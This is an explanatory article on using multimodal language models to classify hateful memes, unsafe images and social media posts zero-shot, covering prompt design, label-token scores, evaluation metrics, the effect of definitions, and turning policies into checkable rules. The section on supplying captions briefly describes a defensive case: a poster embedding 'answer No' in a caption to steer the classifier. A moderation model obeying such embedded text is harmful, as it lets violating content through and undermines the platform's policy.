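# Zero-shot classification of harmful content with multimodal language models

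## What is zero-shot classification of harmful content?

Zero-shot classification of harmful content means using a general-purpose AI model to decide, from written instructions alone, whether a post breaks a rule. The post can be a meme, a photograph, a video or a voice recording, and the instructions can range from a single question to a platform's entire rulebook. "Zero-shot" means that the model has not been trained on this task and that the instructions include no sample posts labelled with the correct answers. The models used are multimodal language models, which take images, and sometimes video or audio, as input together with text.

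The task is part of content moderation, which involves finding posts that violate a platform's policy (its written rules on what people may post) and removing or restricting them. Platforms have long divided this work between human moderators and automated classifiers. Those classifiers needed large numbers of human-labelled posts to be useful, whereas a multimodal language model needs only a prompt.

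### From a meme to a label

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz et al., 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a picture of a skunk captioned "love the way you smell today". The picture is harmless and the caption alone is a compliment, but together they make an insult because the viewer applies the skunk's smell to the person addressed. Replacing the skunk with roses, or the caption with a plain remark about how skunks smell, removes the insult. The researchers used an example that is mean rather than hateful to avoid reprinting real hate speech, but a hateful meme can target an ethnic or religious group in the same way. A program that checks the picture and caption separately would miss the attack, since neither is offensive by itself.

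To classify the skunk meme, a developer inserts it into a prompt template, a fixed instruction text with a slot for each new item. Suppose the template ends with "Does this meme insult someone? Answer Yes or No." Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A vision encoder processes the picture separately. In the common design, which Google outlines in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), its report on an image-moderation model, the encoder divides the image into small non-overlapping patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. A small network called a connector then converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process alongside the words. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues tested on memes in *Zero shot VLMs for hate meme detection*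 (2024), uses this design. It combines an encoder called CLIP, a connector and a language model called Vicuna.

The model receives a meme's caption as pixels because the caption is part of the image. Earlier systems ran separate text-recognition software and added its output to the prompt. Van and Wu (2025) point out in *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* that recent models read meme text well without that help.

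The language model now has one long sequence of vectors. From it the model computes a raw number for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. Each is the probability that this token comes next. Normally software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation until the reply is complete. For a yes/no question the first token can be enough, and a developer with access to the probabilities can get more from it than a bare label. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, use what can be called the label-token score:

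score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If "Yes" has probability 0.30 and "No" has 0.20, the score is 0.60. The developer sets a threshold, often 0.5, and flags content that scores above it. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses.

The score ignores the probability of every other token, which in the example is half the total, spread over openings such as "This" or "I". A model that puts 0.009 on "Yes" and 0.001 on "No" gets a score of 0.90, even though its reply would almost certainly begin with another word. Two reports on guard models (models trained specifically to classify content as safe or unsafe) refine the calculation. *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of spelling variants of "Yes" and of "No" among the most likely tokens, then compares the two totals. The formula in *ShieldGemma 2* adds a small constant to the "Yes" term and twice that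 constant to the denominator, which pulls the score towards one half when both words are improbable. An illustrative constant of 0.01 would lower the 0.90 to 0.63.

A score of 0.5 also isn't a natural cutoff for a model that wasn't trained to have its outputs read as scores. Wang and colleagues asked InternVL2-76B, an open model, whether images showed bloody injuries that indicated imminent death. It scored below 0.5 on a large fraction of the images that did show them.

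The other option is to let the model write a full reply and extract the label afterwards. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) got such long replies from the models of the time that they trained a second, smaller language model to classify each reply as safe, unsafe or uncertain. Software can also block every token that isn't part of a permitted answer, a technique called constrained decoding.

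### Zero-shot, few-shot and trained classifiers

A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, but it can contain any amount of instruction. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (Bonagiri, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the zero-shot setting in its barest form, in which the prompt asks for "harmful" or "harmless" and the model relies on whatever notion of harm it acquired in its general training. A prompt that includes a definition of harm, or a policy of several thousand words, is also zero-shot.

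Few-shot prompting adds a handful of labelled examples to the prompt. It doesn't change the model's parameters, but the examples have to be sent with every request, which makes requests slower and more expensive when the examples include images. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on posts from the social network Bluesky, giving them either Bluesky's written policy or ten past moderation decisions per label. Google's Gemini 3.5 did about equally well with each on a random sample of posts, with an F1 of 0.60 for the policy and 0.59 for the examples (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms). But an open model, Gemma 4, processed about 49 posts a minute with the policy and about 10 with the examples. The examples may have been at some disadvantage because they came from Bluesky's own moderation system,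 and the researchers judged that about one in six of the posts it had labelled were safe.

Fine-tuning adjusts a classifier's parameters in advance, using labelled examples. Most of the conventional image classifiers that Qu and colleagues examined combine a feature extractor such as CLIP with a small component that assigns each image to a class. These classifiers are compact, but most cover only a few kinds of harm, and adding a new kind requires new training data.

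Guard models are also fine-tuned, at a much larger scale. The one described in *Shieldstral* (2026) learned from about 54.1 million samples, each a yes/no question about a piece of content. Older guard models have a fixed list of harm categories, but several recent ones accept a policy at the time of use, including Shieldstral, NVIDIA's model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026), and the model in *SingGuard* (2026). This somewhat blurs the boundary of zero-shot classification, because a guard model given an unfamiliar policy has been trained in moderation but not on that policy.

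A model trained specifically for moderation can do worse than a general-purpose one. On the random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 reached an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general-purpose Llama 4 Scout reached 0.44. This is surely partly because Llama Guard's developers built it to screen chatbot conversations, which look little like social media posts.

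People want zero-shot classification largely because labeling data takes so much time. Kiela and colleagues report that annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each finished meme in the Hateful Memes dataset, which included rebuilding the memes as well as judging them. For 10,000 memes, that comes to 4,500 hours. *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) reports 8.5 minutes per annotator for each meme in a set of 3,544 about COVID-19, or about 1,500 hours with three annotators per meme.

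Labels also go out of date as new conspiracy theories and dangerous challenges appear and platforms rewrite their rules. Majumdar and colleagues count about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and more than 26,000 in Meta's. When a rule changes, a platform may have to relabel data and retrain a fine-tuned classifier, but with a zero-shot model it can edit a paragraph of the prompt instead. According to *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), this also changes who does the work, because policy writers and engineers now have to write the prompt together rather than hand work to each other.

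Editing the policy in a prompt is convenient, but Majumdar and colleagues call it an open question how policy changes affect the models' decisions in practice. Zero-shot classification also still requires some labelling, because someone has to label a test set to find out whether the prompt works. For the Bluesky study, that meant labelling 4,000 posts, with two researchers assigned to each.

### What the models have to classify

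Research on the subject covers a few kinds of task. Much of it studies hateful memes, because they require a model to combine picture and text. Unsafe images are a broader category, including pornography, gore, self-harm and extremist symbols, in photographs and increasingly in AI-generated pictures. Toxic video and speech add time and sound, and researchers often simplify these tasks. For example, Bonagiri and colleagues classified YouTube videos using only their titles and thumbnails.

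Five datasets recur in the experiments.

| Dataset | Content | Question | Harmful / not harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Hateful Memes | 10,000 memes, rebuilt on stock photographs | Hateful? | Even split in the test set |
| MAMI | About 11,000 memes | Misogynous? | 500 / 500 in the test set |
| HARM-C | 3,544 memes about COVID-19 | Harmful? | 124 / 230 in the test set |
| HARM-P | 3,552 memes about US politics | Harmful? | 173 / 182 in the test set |
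| UnsafeBench | About 10,000 real and AI-generated images | Unsafe, in any of 11 categories? | 4,048 / 6,098 overall |

Datasets define harmful content differently. Kiela and colleagues define hate speech as a direct or indirect attack on people because of a characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability. Under this definition, mocking a celebrity is not hateful unless the mockery concerns such a characteristic, and attacking a terrorist group is not hateful either. MAMI, the dataset for a 2022 research competition described in *SemEval-2022 Task 5* (Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues, 2022), covers only misogyny. *MOMENTA* (Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) uses a broader definition for HARM-C and HARM-P, in which a meme is harmful if it could damage a person, an organisation, a community or society, including their reputation. One COVID-19 meme likens American news channels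 to China, implying that they censor. Its annotators classed it as harmful but neither hateful nor offensive, so a model that correctly identified only hate speech would miss it.

For hateful memes in the Hateful Memes set, the annotators also tried to make "benign confounders", near-copies with a new picture or caption that removes the hate, as replacing the skunk with roses does. These confounders make up 40% of the test set, and memes that are hateful only in combination make up another 40%. This made the test hard for the classifiers of 2020. The best scored 69.5% accuracy, a text-only model 62.8%, and the image-only models about 52%, where guessing gives 50%. Trained human annotators scored 84.7%.

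That human figure matters when interpreting any result, because the correct answers are themselves human judgements. Researchers measure agreement between annotators with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.68 for Hateful Memes and 0.47 for UnsafeBench. For the COVID-19 memes, Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues measured about 0.3 in a trial run and about 0.7 after the annotators had practised with the definitions and guidelines.

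### How to read the scores

Accuracy, the share of items a classifier labels correctly, is a poor measure of performance when one class is larger than the other. Researchers in this field mostly use four other measures.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are harmful.
- **Recall** is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low whenever either of them is low.
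- **Macro F1** is the average of the F1 scores of the classes, each class counting equally, so that a classifier cannot score well by doing well on the larger class alone.

Papers give all of these as fractions or percentages. Many also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 50%.

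Precision and recall can differ widely. On Google's internal test of violent images, about a third of which broke the policy, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had a recall of 100%, a precision of 40.2% and an F1 of 57.3%, according to *ShieldGemma 2*. It caught every image that broke the policy, but it flagged roughly four fifths of all the images.

Macro F1 is useful because accuracy can look acceptable even when a classifier finds no harmful content. On HARM-C, a classifier that labels everything "not harmful" is right on 230 of the 354 test memes, an accuracy of 65.0%. For the "not harmful" class, its recall is 100% and its precision is 65.0%, giving an F1 of 78.8%. It finds none of the 124 harmful memes, so its F1 for the "harmful" class is 0. The macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 39.4%. On an evenly split test set such as MAMI, the same classifier gets 50% accuracy and a macro F1 of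 33.3%.

Rizwan and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on HARM-C with their plainest prompt and got 64.97% accuracy, a macro F1 of 39.38% and an area under the curve of exactly 50%, the same scores as answering "not harmful" every time. Two of their seven other prompts gave identical numbers. Much stronger models have replaced LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023, but it is still useful to compare a model's score with what a constant answer would earn on the same data before crediting the model with any skill.

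The other trap is the base rate, the share of items that are harmful, because precision depends on it. A classifier with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate catches 95% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 1% of 10,000 posts are harmful, it catches 95 of those 100 posts but also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged posts are harmful, a precision of about 16%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts, the same classifier would have a precision of 95%.

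Real traffic looks much more like the first case. Majumdar and colleagues judged only 27 of 1,000 random Bluesky posts (2.7%) unsafe. On those 1,000 posts, Gemini 3.5, with the full written policy in the prompt, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. These figures are rough, because with so few unsafe posts a single one changes recall by almost four percentage points. In a second sample, of posts that Bluesky's moderation system had already labelled, 83.7% were unsafe and the model's precision was 0.88.

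The model's precision was higher on the second sample because five in six of the posts there were unsafe. Calculations from the published figures suggest that it did worse on harmless posts, wrongly flagging about 1.5% of them in the random sample and about two thirds in the second, where the harmless posts were ones that Bluesky's system had already misclassified.

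## What goes into the prompt, and do definitions help?

A prompt for classifying memes can contain seven parts: a role, a task, definitions of the labels, criteria, a procedure, supplied text such as the caption, and an answer rule. Published prompts often leave some of these out, but the template below includes all seven. For each meme, software puts the caption in the slot between the braces, then sends the text in the right-hand column, from top to bottom, together with the picture.

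| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Role | You review memes for a social media platform. |
| Task | Decide whether the attached meme is hateful. Judge the picture and the words together. |
| Label definitions | A hateful meme attacks people, openly or by implication, because of their race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, caste, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or serious illness. Every other meme is not hateful, even if it is rude or in bad taste. |
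| Criteria | Count a meme as an attack if it compares the group to animals or objects, presents the group as inferior, calls for violence against the group or for its exclusion, or makes fun of a hate crime. Do not count a meme that repeats hateful words in order to condemn them. |
| Procedure | First identify the people the meme is about. Then work out what the picture and the words mean together. Then compare that meaning with the criteria. |
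| Supplied text | Software read this caption from the image and may have made mistakes: "{caption}" |
| Answer rule | Answer Yes if the meme is hateful and No if it is not. Write nothing else. |

The role should set the standpoint of the judgement. Majumdar and colleagues tell the model that it is an expert content moderator. The prompt in *AHA-Memes* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic memes, describes the model as an expert annotator and also lists the varieties of Arabic to expect, from Modern Standard Arabic to Maghrebi. The list probably helps more than the job title, because it contains information about the posts. The task states the question. Here it also includes an instruction to judge the picture and words together, because in memes like the skunk one, neither is insulting alone.

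The prompt should define every label, so that the model applies the platform's notion of hate instead of its own. *FBHM*, a benchmark of hateful memes (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026), used a prompt that defines "hateful" in detail but describes "not-hateful" as an attack that isn't hateful and follows social norms. Read literally, these definitions leave a picture of a birthday cake without a label, because it attacks nobody. Models can probably infer the intended meaning, but defining one label as everything the other excludes closes the gap without any drawback.

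Criteria break a definition into conditions that a model can check one at a time, and the procedure sets the order of the checks. In *Read as You See*, Pan, Quan and colleagues (2025) have the model identify whom a meme targets and then apply the rules for that target. A mistake about the target can lead to the wrong verdict. When one meme attacked Joe Biden, the model took the target to be LGBTQ people, applied the wrong rules and called the meme harmless. The model also needs space to work through the procedure. The template above asks for three steps but allows only a one-word reply, so the model can write out the steps only if it reasons before it replies.

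The answer rule is there so that software can extract the label from the reply. Bhaskar and colleagues state theirs twice, once after the definitions and again after the caption. When a reply breaks the rule, the item has no label, and the score depends on how the researcher treats it. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 memes in the right format and gets 630 of them right. Its accuracy is 70% if the researcher drops the other 100 and 63% if they count as mistakes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of scanned documents, counts replies in the wrong format as mistakes. This is the safer choice, since a platform can't skip a post because the model's reply was badly formatted. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Mistral-7B, a small open model, declined to answer so often that Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher used software to force its replies into the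 permitted format.

Instructions about the answer format can also influence which answer a model gives. Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested four older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, with a prompt that has a role, a task and an answer format but no definition of "hateful". It shows the format with a sample reply that classifies a meme as non-hateful because it contains nothing offensive. The researchers call the prompt zero-shot, but the sample includes a verdict, and some models may lean towards it. Using a placeholder instead of the label would avoid the problem.

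### Supplying the caption as text

Van and Wu found that recent models mostly don't need text-recognition software (optical character recognition, or OCR), but some prompts from 2026 still include its output.

With newer models, bad OCR may do more harm than good. The FBHM benchmark includes memes with odd fonts and erratic capital letters. Bhaskar and colleagues grouped the errors of Qwen3-VL, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini by topic and found that harmless memes of this kind were the largest source of false alarms for all three. They attribute this to OCR that garbled the friendly words but left the name of the minority intact, so that the name triggered the verdict. This explanation is plausible but inferred from the pattern of errors. Running the same memes with a clean caption, and with none, would test it directly.

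A caption also comes from the person whose meme is under review, who could write "answer No" in it. Putting the caption in quotation marks, or in backticks as Bhaskar and colleagues do, separates it from the instructions. This makes the model less likely to treat the caption as an instruction, though it still can.

Text in the prompt can even replace the image. Pan and colleagues had a small vision model answer separate questions about the people in each meme, covering race, gender, disability, appearance and whether they were famous. A text-only model merged the answers into a description and judged the meme from that. The researchers asked about these attributes directly because models trained to avoid bias often write just "a person", which can leave out the target of the joke. Descriptions from the stronger GPT-4o mini didn't lead to consistently better verdicts, which suggests that image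 recognition wasn't the main limitation.

### The eight-prompt experiment of 2024

*Exploring the Limits of Zero Shot Vision Language Models* (Rizwan et al., 2024) is an early and broad comparison of prompt parts, now mainly of historical interest. This is the later title of the paper behind the HARM-C scores given earlier. Rizwan and colleagues tested eight prompts on five open models and four meme datasets. Each prompt combined one of four inputs (the question alone, with a definition, with OCR text, or with both) with one of two outputs (a label alone or a label with an explanation).

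The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 did best overall, with both the definition and the OCR text in the prompt and only a label in the reply. On MAMI, the dataset of misogynous memes, the two additions raised its macro F1 from 58.1 to 67.6, but the effect of the definition can't be separated from that of the OCR text using these two scores alone.

IDEFICS, an open model from the company Hugging Face, got worse instead. On Hateful Memes, adding the definition alone lowered its macro F1 from 48.8 to 33.4. Random guessing would score about 50, and giving every meme the same label would score 33.3. So the definition led IDEFICS to give nearly every meme the same label, but the model lost little skill because it was already close to guessing.

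To find out why LLaVA misclassified some memes, the researchers divided each of those images into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. They painted one patch white at a time and ran the model again. If the label changes when a patch is covered, that patch contributed to the classification. They then reviewed the results by hand and sorted the mistakes into types.

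Often the dataset's label looked wrong rather than the model's answer. A major portion of the Hateful Memes items the researchers examined in this way were labelled "not hateful" although the researchers considered them hateful. They also found explicitly misogynous memes that annotators had labelled harmless. The model flagged these, and still did so when patches were covered. The researchers were looking at the model's apparent mistakes, where wrong labels are more common, so this proportion doesn't apply to the whole dataset. But with such labels, a definition can make a model better at recognising hate and still lower its score.

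Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the covering test in 2026 on a Qwen3-VL model that they had adapted to memes with training data. Of 50 hateful memes that the model had flagged correctly, 84% kept their label no matter which single patch was hidden. They take this as evidence that the model combines picture and text. The test has two weaknesses: one patch may be too small to remove what makes a meme hateful, and a model that flagged everything would score 100%. However, the hateful memes that the model had missed kept their label much less often, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

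### Gains with GPT-4o, losses in text-only tests

Van and Wu's definition-guided prompt (May 2025) produced much better results than LLaVA or IDEFICS had. They tested it on GPT-4o and other models, with and without OCR text. On the "seen" test set from the first phase of the Hateful Memes competition, GPT-4o with the definition scored higher than every baseline in the comparison in both accuracy and AUROC. On the "unseen" test set from the final phase, it reached about 90% of the AUROC of the strongest competition entry they list, from HateDetectron, a team that had trained its system on labelled memes.

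With this prompt, GPT-4o also beat older multimodal models that were given 32 labelled examples, but those models set a low bar. The 9-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, a Google DeepMind model from 2022, had an AUROC of 63.5% with 32 examples and OCR text, and its open imitation, OpenFlamingo, had 53.8%. *Detecting and Correcting Hate Speech in Multimodal Memes* (2023) had already reported 67.1% on the seen set for a zero-shot LLaVA model. GPT-4o is far stronger than any of these models, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the definition contributed. A fair test would compare the same model with and without the definition.

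Researchers have run that test mostly on text. *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, a study from Delft University of Technology, compared prompts with no definition, with the dataset authors' definition, and with that definition rewritten as structured criteria. It tested Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B on data from HateCheck, a suite of short artificial posts covering specific kinds of hateful and harmless language. Definitions often made the results worse, but these models are very small, with two to three billion parameters, and none of them processes images.

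In *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions*, a bachelor's thesis from the same university, Santos (2026) looked at confidence instead of accuracy. Santos gave Llama-3-8B either no definition, two articles of Bulgarian law or Reddit's first rule, and then calculated the "temperature", the number the model's raw scores must be divided by for its confidence to match its accuracy. A higher temperature means greater overconfidence. It was 3.1 without a definition, 4.3 with the law and 5.0 with Reddit's rule.

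Santos also reports that definitions made the verdicts less consistent, but this is partly an effect of the method. Santos drew the repeated verdicts at random from the corrected probabilities, and a higher temperature moves every probability towards one half. When all three prompts used a temperature of 2, their average uncertainty was similar.

Melis and colleagues ran the most informative text-only test. They collected 20 definitions of hate speech from research, law, platform rules and chatbots, and broke them into 14 elements, such as the target, the characteristics under attack, implicit hate and exceptions. They then built new definitions from these elements, keeping each element's wording fixed so that only the content varied. They tested three small text-only models released between 2022 and 2024 on 3,901 posts from each of three datasets: HateCheck, Learning from the Worst (posts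 that people wrote to fool a classifier) and Measuring Hate Speech (real comments from social media). The table gives macro F1 scores.

| Model | Dataset | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best of 17 built definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | HateCheck | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Learning from the Worst | 72.1 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Measuring Hate Speech | 75.9 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
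| Mistral-7B | HateCheck | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Learning from the Worst | 56.1 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Measuring Hate Speech | 79.1 | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Flan-T5-XL | HateCheck | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Flan-T5-XL | Learning from the Worst | 61.0 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| Flan-T5-XL | Measuring Hate Speech | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.5 |

The dataset's own definition beat no definition in four of the nine rows. The best of the 17 built definitions did so in six, but it was chosen by its results on the same test data, which gave it an advantage. The largest loss, Llama-3's on HateCheck, may be partly due to memorisation. Melis and colleagues suspect that HateCheck was in Llama-3's training data, which would have inflated its score without a definition.

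### Why a definition can lower the score

A definition might lower the score because it conflicts with how annotators labelled the data, biases the model towards one label, or makes the prompt too long for a small model to follow reliably.

Some of the largest effects occur because a model's ordinary understanding of a category conflicts with the dataset's labels. Pan and colleagues wrote guidelines for each dataset by studying its definitions and annotation instructions, and refined them on sample memes. On HARM-C, a set of COVID-19 memes, the guidelines raised the macro F1 of Qwen2.5-14B from 51.5 to 82.0 and that of Mistral-12B from 63.5 to 82.4. On Hateful Memes, whose definition of hate is arguably closer to ordinary usage, the gains were only 2.4 and 6.2 points. The models reasoned step by step both with and without the guidelines, so the guidelines account for the difference.

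Pan and colleagues also tried general advice on spotting harmful memes, which GPT-4o had written for an earlier project. It raised Qwen's score on HARM-C by 14.4 points, about half as much as the tailored guidelines did, but lowered Mistral's score by 4.3 points on HARM-C and by 7.8 on MAMI. The advice was also wordier than the guidelines, so tailoring may not be the only reason the results differed.

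Tailored guidelines can overfit a dataset. Pan and colleagues include exceptions for kinds of sensitive memes that should be classified as harmless, and they acknowledge that these exceptions can reflect biases in the annotation. A prompt that reproduces the annotators' biases scores higher on the dataset without being better at moderation.

Fit between definition and dataset can't be the whole explanation, because a dataset's own definition would then do best nearly every time. In the results of Melis and colleagues, it did worse than no definition at all in five of nine rows, and it beat their plainest general-purpose definition of hate speech in only five of nine.

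*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, an audit of scanned documents, compares a prompt that lists only category names with two prompts that define every category. One uses definitions written to match what the dataset contains, and the other uses dictionary definitions. The dataset's "budget" category, for example, includes check stubs and requests for campaign contributions, which a dictionary definition wouldn't suggest. Since the last two prompts both contain definitions, a difference between their scores would come mainly from how well the definitions fit the dataset, and the same comparison would work for memes.

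The push towards one label explains more of the pattern in the table. Definitions pushed both models further towards the kind of error they already tended to make. Llama-3 tended to flag harmless posts even without a definition, and definitions made it flag more. Mistral tended to miss hate. Definitions reduced its false alarms, but its HateCheck score still fell, so it must have missed even more hate.

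Melis and colleagues took a definition that already listed characteristics such as race and religion and added that hate speech can be implicit, using irony, stereotypes or coded language. On HateCheck, this addition lowered Llama-3's macro F1 from 79.7 to 77.4 and raised Mistral's from 76.9 to 80.7. Each model's score moved in the same direction on the other two datasets. The addition widens the definition, which helps a model that flags too little and hurts one that flags too much. Adding a list of exceptions, which narrows the definition, lowered Mistral's score on all three datasets.

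An element of a definition can also work as intended and still lower the overall score. The exceptions exclude attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions from hate speech, even if they are offensive. With the exceptions in the prompt, Mistral's error rate on posts that look hateful but aren't was 23.3%, down from 34.8% without any definition. But it missed more real hate, and the misses outweighed the gain on these test sets, where 68% of the posts are hateful. The exceptions might well improve results on a platform where almost every post is harmless. It therefore helps to compare how many posts the model flags before and after adding a definition, as well as the F1 score.

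Prompt length explains the least. Melis and colleagues calculated the correlation (from −1 to 1) between definition length and score in the first round of their experiment. For Mistral on HateCheck it was −0.96, but this doesn't show that the model couldn't cope with longer text, because its best score on that dataset came in the second round, from a definition with three more elements. For Flan-T5, longer definitions were correlated with higher scores on all three datasets. Length may still matter for the two- and three-billion-parameter models in the Delft study, but even there a definition adds only a few sentences.

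### Longer policies and newer models

The strongest evidence against the length explanation comes from a September 2026 study of Bluesky by Majumdar and colleagues, whose prompts were far longer. They tested Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6 and open models with four versions of the platform's policy. The shortest had 242 words and described each label in a sentence. The others added the principles behind the policy (1,574 words), detailed rules for applying the labels (1,198 words), or both. F1 on random posts generally rose with the amount of instruction. The detailed rules helped every model, with gains of up to 25%.

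Using the full policy instead of the short descriptions reduced the number of posts Gemma 4 processed per minute by only about a fifth. When the researchers asked models to quote the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma 4 never cited about half of the 177 rules. Many rules could never have applied, so this doesn't necessarily mean that it overlooks parts of a long policy. For instance, the policy forbids evading a ban, which no model can detect from a single post.

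The detailed rules helped mainly by making the models flag fewer posts. With only the short descriptions, the models flagged far more random posts than human annotators did, and the detailed rules roughly halved that rate. For example, the short description of "rude" covers impolite content, including crude language, so a model that reads it literally would flag almost any swearing. The detailed rules exempt crude language that expresses excitement or exasperation and isn't aimed at anyone. For intolerance and threats, similar notes exempt harsh political criticism and dark humour.

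The same push towards one label hurt Mistral, but it helped here because very few of the random posts were unsafe and the models had been flagging too many. A few changed verdicts can produce this effect. For example, if a model flags 80 of 1,000 posts with the short descriptions and 40 with the detailed rules, 96% of its verdicts can stay the same. Majumdar and colleagues found that 95% to 96% of predictions were unchanged across their policy versions. The extra detail made almost no difference to F1 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, most of which were unsafe.

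All four versions define the labels, however, so the experiment compares longer instructions with shorter ones and doesn't test whether including a definition helps. The zero-shot prompts that Bhaskar and colleagues used in May 2026 also always include a definition, along with OCR text. Their macro F1 scores on Hateful Memes, MAMI and FBHM indicate what such a prompt achieves with newer models. The last row gives the score for labelling every meme hateful, or misogynous for MAMI.

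| Model | Hateful Memes | MAMI | FBHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 59 | 64 | 42 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 65 | 74 | 47 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 68 | 79 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70 | 82 | 52 |
| GPT-5 mini | 74 | 85 | 50 |
| Same label for every meme | 33 | 33 | 40 |

Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters, scores 11 points higher on MAMI than the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 did in 2024 with its best prompt. This difference is slightly larger than LLaVA's combined gain from the definition and the caption.

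The scores on FBHM are much lower. Its memes use 25 rhetorical devices, including sarcasm disguised as sympathy and slurs hidden in mathematical notation, each applied to ten groups of people. Two thirds of the memes in the test set are hateful. Pixtral's accuracy was 65.4%, slightly below the 66.7% it would have got by labelling every meme hateful, even though its prompt contained a careful definition of hate and the full text of every caption.

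## How are written rules turned into criteria a model can check?

When the prompt contains a policy, the model must work out which rule applies to a post and whether the post meets every condition in that rule. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, tested eight models on this task, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model rules from Meta's Community Standards and images that each broke one of them. The models identified the right violation only 17% to 27% of the time. Flagging an image under the wrong rule earned no credit, so the models would have scored higher if they only had to label images safe or unsafe. Newer models have since replaced most of the eight.

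OpenAI, which has published ready-made teen safety policies for developers, reports that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules that software can apply. The results include gaps in protection and filters that block too much.

One workaround is to convert each rule into small yes/no questions before any post arrives. Wang and colleagues did this in January 2025 with CLUE, a method that builds on the label-token score. A language model first rewrites the vague rules and splits each rule into preconditions, which must all hold for an image to break the rule. For each image, software then discards irrelevant rules, and a multimodal model scores the preconditions of the rest. The model reasons in writing only about preconditions whose scores are unclear.

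### Making a rule objective

CLUE has a language model rate every rule for objectivity on a ten-point scale. If a rule scores below 9, the model rewrites it and rates it again. For one rule, the objective version raised accuracy from 74% to 98%.

The objective version of a rule may not cover the same images as the original. One original rule used the word "suggestive", and its objective version refers to "an angle exceeding 90 degrees". Two people will agree about an angle far more often than about suggestiveness, but a gymnast doing the splits could meet the new condition, while a deliberately sexualised pose at 80 degrees would not. The angle in a photograph also depends on the camera's position. Moderators usually judge suggestiveness from the framing, facial expression and apparent purpose as well as the pose, and the new rule leaves out those other cues. People who learn the rule can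 also evade it by keeping the angle just under the limit.

Both kinds of loss occur in Bluesky's moderation software, which compares scores from a commercial image classifier, Hive, with fixed thresholds. According to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), some harmful posts narrowly missed a threshold, and the software treated them the same as posts that scored 0.10. Others had near-perfect scores in categories such as "general suggestive", but the software took no action because it had no rule for those categories. A list of objective conditions has the same two weaknesses, since it needs cutoffs and covers only what its writers thought of.

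CLUE's objectivity rating can't detect such losses because it measures only how clear the new wording is. People can check directly whether the meaning survived. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of rules for AI behaviour, seven annotators compared five original rules with versions that a language model had rewritten to be less ambiguous. They gave each rewrite a 1 if it mostly preserved the meaning, a −1 if it changed the meaning significantly, and a 0 if they were unsure. A rewrite passed one test if most annotators gave it a 1 and another if its average score was above zero. Most of the trained rewriting methods passed both tests on most of the rules.

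Those tests are lenient. If four of seven annotators give a rewrite a 1 and the other three give it a −1 because they think it is a different rule, it still passes both tests, with a majority and an average of 0.14. For a moderation policy, a more useful check would be to collect posts on which the old and new wording lead to different verdicts and ask the policy's owners which verdict they want.

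### Splitting a rule into questions

Take a rule against images of bloody injuries that indicate imminent death. It could become three questions:

1. Is a person visible?
2. Does the person have bloody injuries?
3. Do the injuries indicate imminent death?

The image breaks the rule only if all three answers are yes. The third question is still difficult, but the model can now answer it separately from whether the picture looks gruesome.

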